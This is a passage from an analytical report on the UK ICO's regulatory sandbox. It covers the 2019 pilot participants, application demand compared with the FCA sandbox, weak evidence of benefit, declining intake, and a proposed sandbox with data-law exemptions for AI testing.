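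The ICO concluded that the company had probably handled the research data securely and lawfully. That conclusion did not cover live policing, which would need its own legal basis and a fresh assessment of whether each use was necessary. The ICO thought the system would be harder to justify for minor matters such as unpaid road tax or tolls, but acknowledged that the programme had found strong links between minor offending and serious crime. That finding could support using the system against serious criminals, and could also tempt the police to watch large numbers of ordinary drivers.

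### TrustElevate

TrustElevate, the tenth participant, is the only one missing from the ICO's lists of exits for 2020 and 2021. In March 2021 the ICO announced "the final three reports from the beta phase", and TrustElevate's was not among them. The ICO gave no reason for the omission in its review or its lists, and it published no account of the legal advice the company received.

TrustElevate said in evidence to Ofcom, the communications regulator, that it checks a child's age against authoritative data sources, verifies the relationship between child and parent, and then asks the parent for consent. This follows Article 8 of the GDPR, which requires this consent for some uses of younger children's data online. The checks place children in age bands, such as five to nine, so a website can adapt its service to them.

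The company kept working on the product during the pilot. TrustElevate's *Verification of Children Online Project* describes trials with the telecoms company BT in early 2020, as part of a government project on checking children's ages. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial later evaluated the system. The trial's *Trust Elevate* describes a way for parents to allow only certain parts of an online service and to withdraw their permission later, although some of the product's features were not yet active.

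## What did the cohort show about demand?

The ICO had more than six applicants for every place in the pilot. It counted 64 applications in May 2019, though its 2021 review gives 65 without explaining the difference. The ICO expected from the outset to choose around ten, and at first look many of the applications seemed "high quality, viable". The low acceptance rate therefore probably reflects the size of the pilot more than the quality of the applicants.

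The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose sandbox the ICO had taken as a reference point, accepted a larger share of applicants. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied in the sandbox's first year and the FCA accepted 50, or 34%. It ran two rounds that year, averaging 73 applications a round, not many more than the ICO's 64, but it accepted about 25 firms each time.

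### What an application measured

Most firms in the FCA's sandbox needed its authorisation before they could test on customers. The FCA could give them a restricted authorisation for the test, waive some of its rules, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. Applicants also had to show that they needed a sandbox test and were ready to run one. An application to the FCA was therefore some evidence that regulation was keeping a firm from reaching customers. Even so, nine of the 50 firms never ran a test, some because they could not get the partners they needed.

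Applicants did not need a licence from the ICO. A company unsure about data protection law could pay a law firm or launch despite the uncertainty. The sandbox offered free advice but could not waive any rules. Applicants had to be working in a challenging or grey area of the law, but they did not have to show that the law was stopping them. The ICO also kept its themes broad to avoid limiting demand, and it promoted the scheme at its annual conference.

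The 64 applications measure interest in free advice from the regulator. Some applicants may have been stuck, while others may have wanted a second opinion or a connection with the ICO that would reassure their customers. The ICO's review does not follow up the rejected applicants, so it does not show how many dropped their projects and how many went ahead without help.

### Who wanted help, and with what

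Demand came from public bodies as well as companies. Of the ten participants, six were companies, three were public authorities and one, Jisc, was a not-for-profit. Two of the companies were building for public services, Tonic Analytics for the police and Novartis for the NHS.

Much of the help participants needed was fairly basic, such as clearing up confusion over legal roles, data protection impact assessments and anonymous data. The ICO also found that some participants wanted to add datasets to a large analysis before they knew whether the data would be useful. It told them to use data that identified nobody where possible, and to justify any use of personal data with evidence. It also suggested starting with a trial limited to one area, a set number of people, a few types of data or a short period.

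Guidance on controllers and processors already existed, so part of the demand was for help applying known rules to an unusual case. That was a reasonable need, but a different one from the "grey area" the ICO had asked applicants to show.

Questions about roles persisted even after the ICO got better at explaining them. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024), which covers 14 later participants, describes joint control as a regular problem. In one project, several banks wanted to use a shared database to exchange details of customers who posed a risk of financial crime. The ICO thought the banks were joint controllers of the database, but that each bank became a separate controller when it used the information for its own checks.

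Another participant, Zamna, helped airlines check travel documents before passengers reached the airport. Zamna kept coded records of earlier checks because they made its product easier to sell, and the airlines used the same records to verify passengers. The ICO treated Zamna and the airlines as joint controllers despite their different aims, because neither could do its part without the other. Better guidance for beginners would not have settled hard cases like these.

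AI accounted for a minority of the projects, with machine learning central to three of the ten in the pilot. The ICO's review names eight organisations accepted next and describes three as working on AI or an algorithm. Yoti was estimating children's ages, FlyingBinary was helping young people understand the emotional impact of online content, and Good With was building a chatbot for young adults' finances. The review does not break down all the 2019 applications by subject, so AI's share of overall demand may have been higher or lower.

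### Complaints and changes

The ICO asked for feedback after the application stage, after it had agreed the sandbox plans, and before participants left. It surveyed participants and, to a lesser extent, unsuccessful applicants.

Most applicants found the staff helpful but thought the form was too vague about how much to write and what to include. Some wanted the ICO to screen candidates before they filled in the form, so that organisations would not put a lot of work into an application that failed. This was a fair complaint, since more than 50 applications were unsuccessful.

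Participants were happier. All of them said their case officers were taking the time to understand their product, though one wanted the main policy questions identified earlier. Hulme's six-month update quoted Andrew Cormack, Jisc's chief regulatory adviser, who called the discussions "even more productive than we had hoped".

The ICO changed the application process before the next round. Organisations first submitted an expression of interest setting out their basic objectives and timetable. The ICO sorted these, discussed project scope with the promising candidates, and invited a formal application only if both sides still thought it worthwhile. It also let organisations join whenever they fitted its themes and it had staff available, instead of taking a fixed group for a fixed period.

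The themes became narrower too. When the sandbox reopened in November 2020, the ICO wanted projects on data sharing or on its new code for online services used by children. In summer 2021 it added new technologies, such as distributed ledgers and methods for analysing data while it stays encrypted.

These changes probably saved organisations some effort, but they also made demand harder to measure. An organisation outside the themes had little reason to come forward, and early conversations screened out others before they applied. A count of formal applications after 2020 would not be comparable with the 64 received in 2019.

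### How good is the evidence of benefit?

The ICO reported in 2021 that it had "consistently recorded satisfaction levels of 90% from participants". It did not say how many people had answered or what they were asked. It described its exit survey as quantitative but published only general themes from it, for example that participants felt they could use what they had learned in future projects.

According to the 2024 report, participants gave the sandbox team an average of 9.1 out of 10 at the application stage, and 13 of the 14 gave it an average of 9.7 at the planning stage. Eight completed a survey after their projects ended. All eight agreed that they better understood what the law required of their product, and nearly all reported significant savings. Two put the savings at £100,000 to £499,999, and another two at £20,000 to £49,999.

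The ICO did not check these estimates against accounts or invoices, as far as its report shows. The estimates included legal and consultancy fees that participants would otherwise have paid. Such savings benefit the participant, but they shift part of the cost to the ICO, whose staff do the work. The survey was new, which may explain why six participants are missing from it.

A satisfied participant might have built the same product without the sandbox. The applicants rejected in 2019 could have been a rough comparison group if the ICO had tracked how many of them launched a product, how long they took and whether they later broke the law. The comparison would have been imperfect because the ICO picked what it saw as the best applications, but it would have shown more about the sandbox's effect than a satisfaction score.

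The FCA had no comparison group either, but it published figures on some outcomes, while the ICO's review gives no such figures. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the FCA's first round were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after the test.

The ICO's estimates of economic benefit are too broad to fill this gap, because they don't separate out the sandbox's contribution. In a letter to the prime minister and other ministers, the ICO (2026) put the value of its work to British businesses at around £233 million over five years. The ICO's *Objective 2*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025/26, gives the figure more cautiously as "up to approximately £233 million". An earlier estimate by the ICO (2024), of £140 million over a five-year forecasting period, combined the innovation services with guidance, digital tools, business advice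 and other activities.

The claim that the sandbox improved the ICO's guidance is easier to believe. According to the ICO's review, Onfido's project contributed to the guidance on AI, and NHS Digital's to the guidance on special category data. The ICO also expected Heathrow's project to affect its advice on explicit consent. The clearest example came after the pilot, when the work with Yoti led the ICO to amend its definition of when biometric data counts as special category data. This change matters to many organisations that never entered the sandbox, and a satisfaction survey would not measure it.

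The ICO also said that it had "helped to inspire" data protection sandboxes in France and Norway, but the only source its review cites for this is a law firm's blog post about the spread of such schemes. The ICO's sandbox was the first in a country under the GDPR, and the ICO later reported regular requests for meetings from foreign regulators and public bodies planning their own. The French and Norwegian regulators could also have copied financial sandboxes, as the ICO had.

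All of these figures and claims come from the ICO, which had an obvious interest in showing that its service worked.

### Fewer entrants by 2026

The sandbox has stayed small. By the ICO's count, it helped more than 25 organisations in its first five years.

Recent intake looks lower. The ICO's news page lists six new projects in 2024, including one from Meta and one from the Metropolitan Police, and the ICO's *Current projects* lists a seventh, from Animorph. Two organisations joined in 2025: Tribela, which was designing a social media platform for young people, and IDUN Technologies. Only Zebbingo, with a project on designing AI for children, had joined in 2026 by July.

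The drop does not prove that interest has fallen. The ICO admits organisations only when it has the staff, and a run of long projects would leave little room for new ones. For example, the Cancer Awareness Trust, a small organisation, joined in April 2024 with a generative AI project on health. The ICO published the project's exit report nearly two years later, in March 2026, by which time the trust had gone into liquidation.

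### A sandbox with exemptions

In January 2025 the ICO told the government that it would seek a scheme in which businesses could test ideas while temporarily exempt from specific data protection rules. The existing sandbox cannot offer this, and the ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions* warn participants that taking part will not prevent legal or regulatory action. Participants in the 2019 pilot had the ICO's "comfort from enforcement" if they broke the law by accident. The new scheme would let participants lawfully do things that the rules normally forbid.

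The ICO paid for the design work with money from the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body, and planned a citizens' jury on what the public would accept. It published its reports on 30 July 2026. *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the ICO expected limited demand, with about 36 organisations using the scheme through 2040.

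The estimate probably draws on a study that The Public Service Consultants carried out for the ICO from November 2025 to February 2026. Contracts Finder (2026), the government's register of public contracts, gives the study's price as £79,873 and its purpose as "an economic evidence base" for the scheme. Any such forecast depends on when Parliament might pass the necessary law and how many tests the ICO could supervise at once, as well as on how many organisations want an exemption.

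If the scheme opened in 2027, 36 users by the end of 2040 would mean two or three a year, about half the average for the existing sandbox. The comparison is rough because it compares a forecast with actual use, but it fits the evidence from the pilot. Both suggest that more organisations want to know what the law allows than need it suspended.

An exemption would have helped few of the first ten participants. Heathrow might have used one to try its boarding-pass scan on real passengers, if the exemption had covered explicit consent. But an exemption would not have given the housing ministry the legal powers it was looking for in housing law, or given Jisc the evidence that analysing students' data would help those students.

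The ICO still thought the benefits could be "significant". That is possible even if demand is low, because one successful test could produce a widely used service or persuade Parliament to change a rule for everyone. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* reports that the ICO thought existing sandboxes gave little room to use live personal data in ways that push against the principles of the law, and were poorly suited to problems that several regulators have to consider together.

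MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026) adds that the scheme would need an act of Parliament, with safeguards for people's rights and the ICO's independence. The ICO left the government to decide whether to legislate, and promised to make its existing sandbox faster and give participants clearer conclusions.

The government's next step was closer to the 2019 pilot than to the new proposal. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) describes the first round of the AI Growth Lab, a programme that opened in August to applications from law firms and other legal businesses. The round offers 10 to 12 participants up to nine months of free advice, with support from the ICO, on how existing rules apply to their use of AI.
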